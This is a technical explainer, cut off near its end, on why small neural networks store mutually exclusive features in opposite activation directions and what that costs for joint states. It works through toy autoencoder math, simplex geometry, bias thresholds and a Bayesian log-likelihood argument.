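# Opposing feature directions as an encoding of mutual exclusivity in neural networks

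## Features, directions and the two questions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, its activation. Researchers often find that a property of the input, such as being in French, corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. Some networks have to store more properties than their activations have numbers. Small networks trained under this constraint often store two properties in exactly opposite directions, particularly when the two rarely or never occur together.

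Suppose a layer uses a single number to record which side of a coin is up, adding +1 for heads and −1 for tails. An input with no coin gives 0, but an input with both heads and tails would also give 0, so later layers would receive the same number for "both" as for "neither". This loses nothing with a single coin, which can't show both sides up at once. Now suppose the layer records two topics of a text in the same way, with +1 for marine biology and −1 for abstract algebra. The topics rarely occur together, so this nearly always works, but an essay about both would give 0, just like an essay on cookery. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) uses these two pairs to illustrate two different reasons why a network's features might share space.

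### Features, directions and interference

The word "feature" has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property that a human can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron (a single entry of the activation). They used the third, while acknowledging that it is slightly circular. For most purposes, a looser definition is enough, in which a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, with a value that measures how strongly the property is present.

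A feature's direction is the vector that the network adds to the activation, scaled by the feature's value, when the feature is present. For values x₁, x₂, … and directions W₁, W₂, …, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. This is an empirical claim about networks, and the best-known evidence for it comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". It also has exceptions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites quantities that vary along curves and concepts that spread over several dimensions.

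A space of m dimensions holds at most m directions at right angles to one another. A network that represents more features than that must let some of the directions overlap, and the name for this is superposition. What overlap does becomes visible when a later part of the network tries to read a feature back. The simplest way to do so is to take the dot product of the activation with the feature's own direction: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, split the outcome for feature i into parts, where bᵢ is a constant that the network learns:

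readout of i = ‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ

The first term is the signal, the feature's own value times the squared length of its direction. The sum is interference, which Shi and colleagues call cross-talk. It is the amount that other active features add or subtract because their directions overlap with Wᵢ. Where Wᵢ·Wⱼ is negative, an active feature j lowers the readout of feature i. For directions of length 1, the product reaches its minimum of −1 when the two directions are exact opposites. Such a pair, like the two sides of the coin above, is called antipodal.

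Interference can also help. Prieto and colleagues trained networks to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages, and found that "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas", a word it often accompanies. Overlap between two directions may therefore carry information about how the features co-occur in the data, which makes it at least plausible that opposition does too.

### The toy autoencoder

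Much of the work on opposing directions goes back to one small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrower layer. Elhage and colleagues chose the features themselves, so they knew exactly what the network had to store.

The input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

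h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns, and its i-th column is the direction Wᵢ of feature i. The short list h is the activation. Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged, so the i-th entry of Wᵀh is the dot product of h with Wᵢ, the readout described above. The bias b holds one learned constant per feature. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces every negative number with 0 and leaves the others alone. Training adjusts W and b to lower the loss

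L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

which adds up the squared errors over all inputs and features, with a weight Iᵢ for how important each feature is. No term in it mentions exclusivity, or geometry of any kind. Whatever arrangement the directions take on, they take on because it lowers the reconstruction error, or because the optimiser happened to get stuck there.

The ReLU makes it useful to give two features opposite directions. Let n = 2, m = 1, W = [1, −1] and b = 0, and let the input be x = (0.8, 0), so only the first feature is active. Then h = 0.8 and WᵀWx = (0.8, −0.8). Without a ReLU, the model would output −0.8 for the absent feature, a squared error of 0.64. The ReLU turns the −0.8 into 0, so the reconstruction is perfect. By symmetry, the same holds when only the second feature is active. If the two directions overlapped positively, the interference would be above zero and the ReLU would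 leave it unchanged. A negative bias can remove it, but also shrinks the true signal. Negative interference therefore adds no error as long as only one feature is active at a time. Elhage and colleagues show that in the purely linear version of the model, storing more features than there are dimensions never helps.

The arrangement a model learns depends on how sparse the features are. With five features of differing importance and two dimensions, a model trained on dense data gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and left out the rest. Elhage and colleagues found that at 80% sparsity the four most important features formed two antipodal pairs and the fifth was left out, while at 90% all five were represented as the corners of a pentagon. For two features in one dimension, they compared the three natural candidates, W = [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1]. The last represents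 both features but means "losing the ability to represent [1,1]", the state in which both are on.

### Rarely together and never together

In the basic version of these experiments, each feature is active or inactive independently of the others. Elhage and colleagues also built sets of features they called anticorrelated. With probability S, every feature in the set is zero; otherwise exactly one, picked at random, is active. The term "anticorrelated" is a little weak, since two features in the same set are never active together.

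Two features can be anticorrelated without being mutually exclusive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the usual definition of independence, in which the probability of A and B together equals the probability of A times the probability of B. Two features are anticorrelated when their joint probability is below that product. If two independent features each occur in a tenth of all inputs, both occur in about one input out of a hundred. If they instead occur together in one out of a thousand, they are strongly anticorrelated but not mutually exclusive, because they do sometimes occur together.

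Two features are mutually exclusive if they cannot occur together. If each of them sometimes occurs, they must also be anticorrelated, but anticorrelated features are not necessarily mutually exclusive. "Cannot" has several senses, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten different uses of it, including that bachelors cannot be married and that chess players cannot castle out of check. Three grounds for exclusivity matter for the question of what a network has learned.

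- Logic, together with the meanings of the words, rules out a whole number that is both odd and even. Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner give the standard test, on which a statement is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic.
- The laws of nature rule out a sphere that is made of uranium and also more than a mile across. There is no contradiction in the idea, but uranium has a critical mass, and a lump that size could never hold together.
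- Accident alone accounts for the absence of a sphere that is made of gold and more than a mile across. None exists, and probably none ever will, though no law forbids it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* compares the uranium and gold generalisations because they look so alike. They would look even more alike in a training set. If two features never co-occur, their joint count is zero whatever the reason, and a loss that sums over the inputs, like the one above, has no term for the joint state. That evidence alone can't distinguish the pair "odd" and "even" from the pair "gold" and "a mile wide". A training set will usually add narrower accidents, such as a collection of photographs in which every zebra stands in daylight.

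The difference matters when the network receives new inputs, which will eventually include a zebra at night but never a number that is both odd and even. This distinction is too simple for language models, because a text can describe a mile-wide ball of uranium or assert that a number is both odd and even, and a model processing that text may need to represent its meaning.

### Directions in larger networks

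In the toy autoencoder, the feature directions are the columns of W. In a language model they aren't known beforehand, and researchers often estimate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the first. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) defines an SAE as a network that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary, with coefficients that are never negative and mostly zero. Each learned unit has its own direction and is called a latent.

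An SAE latent's coefficient cannot be negative, so the latent can push along its direction but never backwards. A quantity that runs both ways on one axis, such as sentiment, therefore takes two latents pointing in opposite directions. *AbsTopK* (2025) criticizes this and proposes signed coefficients instead. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the result of such a split as "two mutually exclusive units". This exclusivity comes from the format of the SAE, regardless of the concept the latents represent.

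An SAE can also find the axis of a genuine pair but miss one of the two features on it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes an SAE trained on the toy model, where features 0 and 5 were almost perfectly antipodal. A single latent lay along their shared axis, so it matched both features nearly exactly if the sign is ignored. It activated every time feature 0 was present and never for feature 5.

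### Causal graphs and interventions

Besides listing a network's features, interpretability researchers often want to know which features affect which others, and for this they use causal graphs. The nodes of a causal graph are variables, each with a set of possible values, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gas grill, in which Flame = Gas level × Igniter. Arrows therefore run from the gas level and the igniter to Flame, and another runs from Flame to how well the meat cooks.

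Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside and cutting it off from its usual causes. An intervention on the flame replaces the equation for Flame with Flame = 1, as if someone had poured kerosene into the grill and lit it with a match. This changes how the meat cooks but not the gas level.

Applied to a network, this involves two causal models. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the network, with all its neurons and weights, as the low-level model, and a researcher's hypothesis about the algorithm it runs as the high-level model. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues develop the theory of when the high-level model counts as a faithful simplification of the low-level one. Roughly, interventions on the high-level model must correspond to interventions on the network that have matching effects.

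### The two questions

One question is whether a network that puts two features in opposite directions is encoding that they exclude each other, or whether its inability to represent both at once is a side effect of saving space. Ivanov and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They call interference incidental when features share dimensions only because they seldom co-occur, as with marine biology and abstract algebra, and structural when the shared space reflects a real relation, as with heads and tails. An antipodal pair could be either.

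Training sets a network's weights, so the question of whether the network opposes two features deliberately has to be restated, and there are two reasonable ways to do so. The first is to ask whether the training loss favours the opposition. Elhage and colleagues found something similar in their toy models, where anticorrelated features tended to end up with negative interference between them. In the weak form of this reading, opposition may lower the loss simply because it is an efficient way to pack sparse features. In the strong form, it may lower the loss because these two particular features exclude each other, in which case training on data where they co-occur should remove the opposition.

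A much stronger reading of "deliberately" is that later layers use the opposition, so that some further computation would go wrong if the two directions were merely unrelated. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. Showing that a decoder can recover a feature from the activation ranks well below showing that an intervention changes the network's behaviour through the claimed pathway. The toy autoencoder provides little evidence about use in this sense, because only the readout is downstream of its activation.

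The other question is how a causal graph should represent such a pair. The obvious graph has one yes-or-no variable for each feature, which gives four combinations of values, but the activation has only three distinct states. Setting both variables to "on" produces the activation that stands for "neither". This breaks the usual assumption in causal models that variables can take their values independently of one another. Either the graph has the wrong variables, or it needs a rule for the combination that the network cannot represent.

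## What opposing directions do to joint states

An antipodal pair stores two features on one axis, so its effect on joint states comes down to a subtraction. With W = [1, −1], the activation is

h = x₁ − x₂

The network keeps the difference between the two values and discards their sum, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change the activation h. The states (1, 1) and (0, 0) both give h = 0, and the states (1, 0.5), (0.8, 0.3) and (0.5, 0) all give h = 0.5.

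A collision occurs when two joint states produce the same activation. Later layers can't undo it, however large they are, because they would have to map one input to two different outputs. A decoder can only choose between the states based on how often each occurs. Shi and colleagues work through the case where each feature is either on or off, and is on with probability p independently of the other. For p = 0.1, neither feature is on in 81% of inputs and both are on in 1%, so choosing "neither" for h = 0 is right about 99% of the time, but always wrong when both features are on.

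The toy autoencoder's readouts, ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second, amount to this guess. They turn (0.8, 0.3) into (0.5, 0), which removes the weaker feature and reduces the stronger one by the weaker one's value. Shi and colleagues measure how well features are recovered overall with R², the share of a feature's variance that a decoder accounts for. For on-or-off features they get R² = 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 0.89 for p = 0.1 and approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

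These readouts also exclude each other, because ReLU(h) is positive only when h is above zero and ReLU(−h) only when h is below zero. This holds for every value of h, including values that no input would produce, such as one that a researcher sets by hand.

With a positive bias b, the readouts ReLU(h + b) and ReLU(−h + b) are no longer mutually exclusive, since both are positive whenever h lies between −b and b. For b = 0.2, the state (0.8, 0.7) gives h = 0.1 and readouts of 0.3 and 0.1, so both features come out as on. But the empty input gives readouts of 0.2 and 0.2, which also reads as both features on. The bias doesn't recover the joint state, because an input with both features on can still give the same h as the empty input. It only changes the readout for that h from "neither" to "both".

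There is a simple way to see why one of the two has to go. Each readout switches on at one point of the axis, and two points cut a line into at most three intervals, which leaves room for three of the four on/off combinations. With a negative bias, the middle interval is "neither"; with a positive bias, it is "both". (With no bias at all, the interval shrinks to the single point h = 0, which reads as "neither".)

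Elhage and colleagues show that the loss on an empty input is purely a penalty on positive biases, so sparse data favours "neither". In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) analysed the autoencoder with two dimensions and exactly one active feature per input. In their standard solution with two antipodal pairs, every direction has length 1 and the paired features have biases of 0. Only features that the model leaves out have positive biases.

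### Three senses of "unrepresentable"

It is natural to say that an antipodal pair can't represent "both on". This could mean any of three things:

- No input produces the state. This is a fact about the data, or about the world behind it.
- The state collides with another state. This is a fact about the feature directions, and about which other states are possible.
- No activation makes both readouts positive, so the joint readout is unreachable. This is a fact about the directions and biases that the later part of the network uses to read the features.

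For W = [1, −1], the collision holds for any data, and the joint readout is unreachable as long as the biases are zero or negative. The weights alone don't determine whether any input produces the joint state. In the basic experiments of Elhage and colleagues, the features are independent, so both are sometimes on. In their anticorrelated sets, this never happens during training, although a researcher can still feed (1, 1) to the trained model afterwards. If the joint state never occurs, the collision is harmless because only one of the two colliding states occurs.

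The unreachable readout has a formal theory of its own. Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023), in *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, studied classifiers that can give one input several labels at once. Each label has a weight vector, and the label is on if the dot product of that vector with the activation is positive. They call a combination of labels "argmaxable" if at least one activation produces it. For n labels in d dimensions, provided the weight vectors are in general position (no d of them are linearly dependent), the number of argmaxable combinations is

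2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Three labels in two dimensions can therefore produce only six of the eight combinations, and adding biases raises this to seven. Two labels in one dimension get two of the four, namely "first only" and "second only". Biases add one more, as in the argument about intervals above.

The combinations that a readout can't produce may well occur in the data, so a readout's inability to produce a combination isn't evidence that the combination is impossible. Grivas and colleagues trained a classifier with 50 dimensions on MIMIC-III, a clinical dataset with 8,921 labels. One test example had seven active labels, a combination that the classifier couldn't predict from any activation.

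A readout can also be unreachable without a collision. Suppose two features have directions at right angles, so the activation preserves both values perfectly, but the next layer reads only along W₁ − W₂ and its reverse. Those two readouts can never both be positive, and the opposition is entirely in the weights that read the features.

### Directions that are not quite opposite

Now let the two directions have length 1 and any angle θ between them, with cosine c. If the features have values a and b, the readouts before the ReLU are

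a + cb and b + ca

When both features are fully on, each readout is 1 + c, where c is the cosine of the angle between their directions. The readout is 0.5 at 120°, 0.13 at 150° and 0 at 180°, so angles between 90° and 180° weaken the joint state without removing it.

When the two values are unequal, the weaker feature is lost if its value is at most |c| times the stronger one's. At 120°, the state (1, 0.6) gives readouts of 0.7 and 0.1, so both features remain, but (1, 0.4) gives 0.8 and −0.1, and the ReLU sets the second readout to 0. If the two values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the share of joint states in which both readouts stay positive is also 1 + c. That share is half at 120°, about 13% at 150°, and about 1.5% at 170°.

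A negative bias can finish the job. Suppose each readout has to exceed a threshold β before it counts, which is the same as a bias of −β. The state (1, 1) then turns both readouts off once

1 + c ≤ β

For values up to 1, this threshold keeps any joint state from turning both readouts on. Before the threshold, the two readouts add up to (1 + c)(a + b), which is at most 2(1 + c), so they can't both exceed 1 + c. At 150°, a threshold of 0.15 is sufficient, but it also subtracts 0.15 from the readout of any feature that is on by itself.

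Ordinary inputs therefore can't turn on both readouts at once, but some other activations can. The vector t(W₁ + W₂) gives t(1 + c) − β on each readout, which is positive if t is large enough. At 170° with a threshold of 0.1, both features turn on if a researcher scales W₁ + W₂ by more than about 6.6. At 180° no multiplier works, because W₁ + W₂ is zero.

### Recovering both values with another decoder

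Two directions at any angle other than 0° or 180° are linearly independent, meaning that neither is a multiple of the other. Every pair of values then has an activation of its own, and nothing collides. The two readouts before the ReLU, r₁ and r₂, give two equations in the two unknowns a and b, with the solution

a = (r₁ − c r₂) / (1 − c²)

b = (r₂ − c r₁) / (1 − c²)

At 120°, the state (1, 1) gives r₁ = r₂ = 0.5, and the formula returns a = 0.75 / 0.75 = 1. The activation therefore preserved the original values, and the decoder caused the reduced readouts.

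This second decoder reads the first feature along a new direction, (W₁ − cW₂)/(1 − c²), which is perpendicular to W₂ and so picks up nothing from the second feature. Shi and colleagues call such a readout untied, because its directions don't have to equal the feature directions. But the new direction has length 1/sin θ, so if the activation contains random noise of equal size in all directions, the readout multiplies that noise by 1/sin θ. Separating components that aren't perpendicular is common in signal processing, and *Beyond Bandlimited Sampling* (2008) notes that it can increase noise significantly.

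| Angle | Cosine c | Each original readout when both features are at 1 | Noise gain of the second decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.15 |
| 150° | −0.87 | 0.13 | 2 |
| 170° | −0.98 | 0.015 | 5.8 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | no recovery |

The last row differs from the others because at 180° the two readouts are the same number with opposite signs, which leaves only one equation for two unknowns. For two independent on-or-off features that are equally common, Shi and colleagues find that the best linear decoder has an R² of exactly 1/2, no matter how rare the features are.

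Trained networks come close to this limit. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* examines a toy model in which two of the antipodal pairs have cosines of −0.9998 and −0.9999, so neither pair strictly collides. But the noise gains are about 50 and 70, so noise worth 1% of a feature's full value would become an error of 50% or 70%. Whether such a pair has lost its joint state depends on how precise the activation is and on whether a decoder that sensitive would lower the training loss. For most purposes it seems fair to treat the two pairs as exactly opposite.

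The second decoder also has to work on the activation itself, because the original readouts may lose the information it needs when they pass through their ReLUs. With directions 120° apart, the states (1, 0.2) and (0.9, 0) produce different activations, but both give readouts of (0.9, 0) after the ReLUs. The layer that reads a pair of directions can therefore create collisions even when the directions themselves have none.

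Finally, the calculation assumes that no third feature shares the plane of the first two. In superposition there often is one.

### Sets of three or more

Many mutually exclusive sets have more than two members, such as the seven days of the week. The feature directions for such a set can't all be opposite to one another, because if W₂ and W₃ both point opposite to W₁, they point in the same direction.

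How far apart can n directions be, then? Suppose they all have length 1 and every pair has the same cosine c. The squared length of their sum is n + n(n − 1)c. A squared length can't be negative, so

c ≥ −1/(n − 1)

*Imitate Optimal Policy* (2025) gives this bound as the largest equal separation that n vectors can have. Vectors reach it when they form a regular simplex, which takes up n − 1 dimensions. Two features form an antipodal pair, three form a triangle, with their directions 120° apart, and four form a tetrahedron. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the same arrangement outside the toy autoencoder, in a classifier's average activations for each class late in training.

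If the directions reach the bound, they add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all n features leaves the activation unchanged. This is the same collision as in the antipodal pair, but producing it requires changing all n features.

Shi and colleagues use the triangle as an example. If only one feature is active, the ReLU readout recovers its value exactly, however large it is. If all three are active with the same value, the activation is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this input from an empty one. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the same triangle with colours, using one direction each for red, green and blue. A dark red, (1/3, 0, 0), has the same activation as a salmon, (1, 2/3, 2/3), which contains 2/3 more of each colour. White and black share an activation for the same reason. But no two mixtures of at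 most two of the three colours share an activation, so yellow, which is red and green together, can be distinguished from every other such mixture.

A decoder can read such a mixture by first finding which two directions the activation lies between and then solving the two equations from before. No single linear decoder can recover all three colours, because the plane has only two dimensions. The original ReLU readouts are less accurate. When red and green are both at 1, they show the right two colours as on but give each a value of 0.5.

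A triangle of feature directions doesn't treat its members as exclusive in the way that an antipodal pair does. In a stylised three-dimensional example, Ivanov and colleagues place "rock", "paper" and "scissors" in a triangle and "heads" and "tails" at opposite ends of a separate axis. The options within each set are mutually exclusive in the real world. But when "heads" and "tails" are turned on together, they cancel in the activation, while turning on "rock" and "paper" together gives a readout of 0.5 for each and zero for "scissors".

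Larger simplexes weaken joint states even less. When k of the n features are at 1 and the rest at 0, each active feature has a readout of

(n − k)/(n − 1)

and each inactive one has −k/(n − 1), which the ReLU turns into 0. Among ten features, two that are on together read 8/9 each. Five read 5/9 each and nine read 1/9 each. Only when all ten are on do the readouts vanish.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues count a readout as correct if it is positive for exactly the features that are on. By that standard, the readout from a simplex of ten on-or-off features is correct for 1,023 of the 1,024 possible combinations. If the ten features are mutually exclusive, only the empty state and the ten single features are allowed, so the other 1,013 combinations are forbidden. The geometry merges only one of these with an allowed combination. In an antipodal pair, the only forbidden combination is the one the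 geometry loses, but this doesn't hold for larger sets.

Ten features could instead form five antipodal pairs at right angles to one another, which takes five dimensions rather than the simplex's nine. Of the 45 possible pairs of active features, 5 would then cancel completely and the other 40 would read at full strength. No arrangement can oppose all the pairs strongly, because the argument about the length of the sum also applies to unequal cosines and shows that the average cosine over all pairs is never below −1/(n − 1). The simplex and the five antipodal pairs both reach this minimum, which is −1/9 for ten features, but the antipodal arrangement concentrates the opposition in 5 pairs instead of spreading it evenly.

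In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) trained the toy autoencoder on larger sets of mutually exclusive features. Their model had 12 dimensions for 40 features, in two groups of 20. For each group, a quarter of the inputs activated none of its features, and the rest activated exactly one. After training, the directions of one group were at right angles to those of the other, and each group occupied five dimensions.

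A simplex of 20 features needs 19 dimensions, so with only five, many more combinations must interfere. Huang and Hahn point out that features which are active together may partly cancel, and that the reconstruction can then be totally different from the input. This can't happen to the same degree for most pairs, because the average cosine within a group of 20 directions of equal length is at least −1/19. When two members of the group are active together, each would therefore be read at an average of at least 18/19 of its full strength, before any bias. Tight packing may still make some forbidden pairs unreadable.

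### What a bias has to add

Geometry alone excludes a pair of features only when their directions are exactly opposite. When the angle between them is obtuse, the geometry only weakens the joint readout, so excluding the pair also requires a negative bias, often a large one.

In a simplex of ten, two features that are on together each read 8/9, so the threshold must be at least 8/9 to turn both off. A feature that is on alone then reads at most 1/9. Longer directions can make up for this, and they make the exclusion perfect for features that are always either 0 or 1. If every direction has a squared length of 9 and every bias is −8, a single feature at 1 reads 9 − 8 = 1, and two features at 1 each read 9 × 8/9 − 8 = 0.

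A threshold that excludes joint states can also remove graded values of a single feature. In the same model, a lone feature at 0.8 gives 7.2 − 8, which is below zero, so the threshold removes it. In general, a threshold that excludes a pair with cosine c also removes every lone feature whose value is 1 + c or less, and lengthening the directions doesn't change that. The threshold removes none of the range at 180°, the lower half at 120°, and all of it at 90°, so a common threshold can't make perpendicular features exclusive.

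The toy autoencoder's learned biases are usually smaller and serve a different purpose. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that a small negative bias removes the slight positive readouts of features that are off, so exactly the features that are on can be recovered. The bias may exclude some pairs as a by-product. For five features in a regular pentagon, Chen and colleagues calculate an optimal length of 1.170 and a bias of −0.282. Two features 144° apart, both at 1, then each have a readout of 1.37 × 0.191 − 0.282, or about −0.02, which is just low enough to turn both off.

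Their joint activation isn't zero, however. It equals the activation that the feature between them would produce alone at a value of 0.62, and the readout for that absent feature is 0.56. When both features are present, the pentagon's output therefore shows a third, absent feature instead, whereas an antipodal pair's output shows neither feature.

For a hexagon, Chen and colleagues give a feature vector length of 1.321 and a bias of −0.618. With these values, two features 120° apart don't fully suppress each other. When both are 1, the model outputs 0.25 for each. It outputs 1.13 for the absent feature between them, the same as if that feature were the only one on.

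## The case that the geometry encodes exclusivity

An antipodal pair fails only when both of its features are active. If they are never active together, no information is lost, and it's natural to think that the weights encode their mutual exclusivity in the data.

No single work seems to defend this view in full. Elhage and colleagues supply the main experiment. Research on decision-making in the brain supplies an argument that a signed axis is the right way to weigh two exclusive options. Older research on recurrent networks describes circuits whose weights prevent units from being active together. Applying either line of research to feature directions goes beyond the original works.

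### Partners that never meet

Elhage and colleagues trained several toy autoencoders with four features and two hidden dimensions. The features came in two pairs, and at most one feature in each pair was active at a time. After training, the features in each pair pointed in opposite directions. In a companion experiment with autoencoders of the same size, the features in each pair were always active together and ended up at right angles.

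Elhage and colleagues report this without calculating the reconstruction error of the alternatives, but the calculation is short. Suppose one set contains features a₁ and a₂, and the other contains b₁ and b₂. Each set is active on 10% of inputs, independently of the other, all directions have length 1, and all biases are 0. If a₁ is opposite a₂ and b₁ is opposite b₂, with the two axes at right angles, no input activates two features on the same axis, so the model reconstructs every input perfectly.

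Now pair the features across sets, with a₁ opposite b₁ and a₂ opposite b₂. Both sets are active on 1% of inputs, and in half of those cases the two active features are opposites. The share of inputs with a collision is

0.1 × 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.005

or 0.5%. In a collision between values x and y, both outputs are too low by the smaller value, so the squared error is 2 × min(x, y)². This averages 1/3 for values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which makes the expected loss over all inputs about 0.0017.

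That penalty is small compared with leaving out one feature entirely, which would add about 0.017 to the loss, since each feature is active on 5% of inputs and its squared value averages 1/3. More generally, if each set is active with probability q, pairing across sets adds q times as much loss as leaving out one feature. The pressure to pair exclusive partners is therefore weak when features are rare, and it may not always determine which geometry the network learns, because Elhage and colleagues found that gradient descent has trouble moving from one geometry to another.

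Still, there are three ways to divide four features into two opposite pairs, and only one adds nothing to the loss. If training reliably finds that one, the weights carry information about which features never occur together. Someone who knew that the data contained two sets of mutually exclusive features, but not which features belonged to which set, could work out the sets from the directions. Without that knowledge the inference is much weaker, since independent features form opposite pairs too.

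Two later experiments help show how strongly the data determine the arrangement. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared the cosines between class directions in ten models trained on the same kind of data. For six classes in two dimensions, the cosines from two models had an average correlation of 0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated, 0.47 when they were correlated in pairs, and 0.92 under what the paper calls global correlations. For 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the corresponding figures were 0.17, 0.25 and 0.80. An arrangement that recurs across random starting points must come from the data or the task. But pairwise correlations had only a modest effect in the larger models, and the experiments varied correlation in general, not exclusivity.

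In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained 1,200 small autoencoders, varying the strength of a gate that reduced how often two features, A and B, occurred together. They counted the runs in which the cosine between the two features' directions fell below −0.9. This happened in 13 of 240 runs without the gate, 61 of 240 with the gate at a quarter of its maximum, and 116 of 240, still fewer than half, at the maximum. The trend fits the view that the geometry encodes exclusivity, but Samanta and colleagues note that the gate also changed how often each feature occurred at all, so rarity may explain some of the increase.

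### The argument from evidence

So far, the case for representing two mutually exclusive features with opposing directions is only that it does no harm. A stronger argument is that it is correct, because evidence for one is evidence against the other.

Let H₁ and H₂ be two hypotheses of which exactly one is true, such as that a coin shows heads and that it shows tails. Let e be the evidence, and write ℓ₁ = log P(e | H₁) and ℓ₂ = log P(e | H₂) for the log-likelihoods, which measure how well each hypothesis predicts the evidence. Bayes' theorem gives

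P(H₁ | e) = P(H₁) exp(ℓ₁) / [P(H₁) exp(ℓ₁) + P(H₂) exp(ℓ₂)]

Dividing the top and bottom by the numerator gives

P(H₁ | e) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d − r))

where d = ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ and r = log [P(H₁)/P(H₂)], the log of the prior odds. The evidence enters only through the difference d. Adding the same amount to both log-likelihoods leaves the posterior unchanged, because that amount reflects how surprising the evidence is on either hypothesis and favours neither.

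An antipodal pair computes this kind of difference. If x₁ and x₂ are the log-likelihoods, the activation h = x₁ − x₂ discards only their sum, which is irrelevant to choosing between the hypotheses. Independent pieces of evidence add along the axis. If one witness's report favours heads by three to one (+1.1) and another's favours tails by three to one (−1.1), the total is 0 and the probability returns to its prior value, as it should. On this reading, strong support for both options should produce the same activation as no support for either.

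Neuroscientists have long used this argument for decisions between two alternatives. Gold and Shadlen (2001), in *Neural computations that underlie decisions about sensory stimuli*, propose that the brain accumulates information into one quantity, the log likelihood ratio, which is d. Gold and Shadlen (2002) connect the idea to Alan Turing's codebreaking, where the task was to determine whether two messages used the same encoding scheme or different ones. The best statistical test between two hypotheses adds up log odds until the total reaches a positive or a negative criterion. Kira, Yang and Shadlen (2015), in *A Neural Implementation of Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, found that monkeys making choices based on a sequence of symbols approximated this test. More reliable symbols had more influence on both the choice and the neural activity.

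Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features, which record whether a discrete property holds, from value-coding features, which record a real number. In the toy autoencoder, h = 0.1 means that the first feature is present with a value of 0.1 and the second is absent. If h is instead a log-likelihood ratio and the priors are equal, h = 0.1 means that the first hypothesis has a probability of about 52%. The axis then stores a single variable in one dimension, so nothing is in superposition.

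### Where the argument from evidence fails

The derivation requires the hypotheses to be exhaustive as well as exclusive, and many exclusive pairs are not exhaustive. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* gives "pressure too high" and "pressure too low" as an example of positive and negative evidence on a single direction, but pressure can also be normal.

With a third hypothesis H₀, that neither option holds, the posterior depends on two numbers, ℓ₁ − ℓ₀ and ℓ₂ − ℓ₀, but the axis keeps only the difference between them. Suppose all three hypotheses have equal priors and the evidence favours H₁ and H₂ equally. Then h = 0, and later layers receive the same activation however likely the evidence is under H₀. If the evidence is ten times as likely under each of H₁ and H₂ as under H₀, the probability of "neither" is 1/21, or about 5%. If it is a tenth as likely, the probability is 1/1.2, or about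 83%.

For a text about coins, h = 0 could mean any of the following:

- The text mentions no coin, so the probability that some coin shows heads is 0.
- It mentions one coin, hidden under a hand, so the probability is 1/2.
- It mentions two coins, one showing heads and the other tails, so the probability is 1.

No decoder can give the right answer for all three. The anticorrelated features in the toy autoencoder don't meet the condition either. If each set is active on 10% of inputs, then "neither" is true of that set on the other 90%. Reading h = 0 as "neither" is a sensible guess, but the derivation justifies a different inference.

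The argument does extend to larger sets of options. For n hypotheses,

P(Hᵢ | e) = P(Hᵢ) exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ P(Hⱼ) exp(ℓⱼ)

and adding the same constant to every ℓ multiplies the top and bottom by the same factor. The posterior therefore depends on n − 1 differences. A regular simplex of n directions occupies n − 1 dimensions and discards exactly this common amount, so it is a natural code for n exclusive and exhaustive options, in the way that an antipodal pair is for two. If "none of them" is also possible, there are n + 1 hypotheses and the code needs n dimensions, the same number as giving each option a dimension of its own. The saving in space is therefore legitimate only if one of the options must hold.

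### Networks whose weights forbid joint activity

Some networks encode exclusion much more literally. In *Permitted and Forbidden Sets in Symmetric Threshold-Linear Networks*, Hahnloser, Seung and Slotine (2003) studied recurrent networks, in which neurons repeatedly influence one another until their activity settles. Each neuron applies a ReLU to its input, and the connections are symmetric, so neuron i affects neuron j as strongly as j affects i. A set of neurons is permitted if some input can make them all active in a stable steady state, where activity stays constant and returns to the same values after a small disturbance. Otherwise, the set is forbidden.

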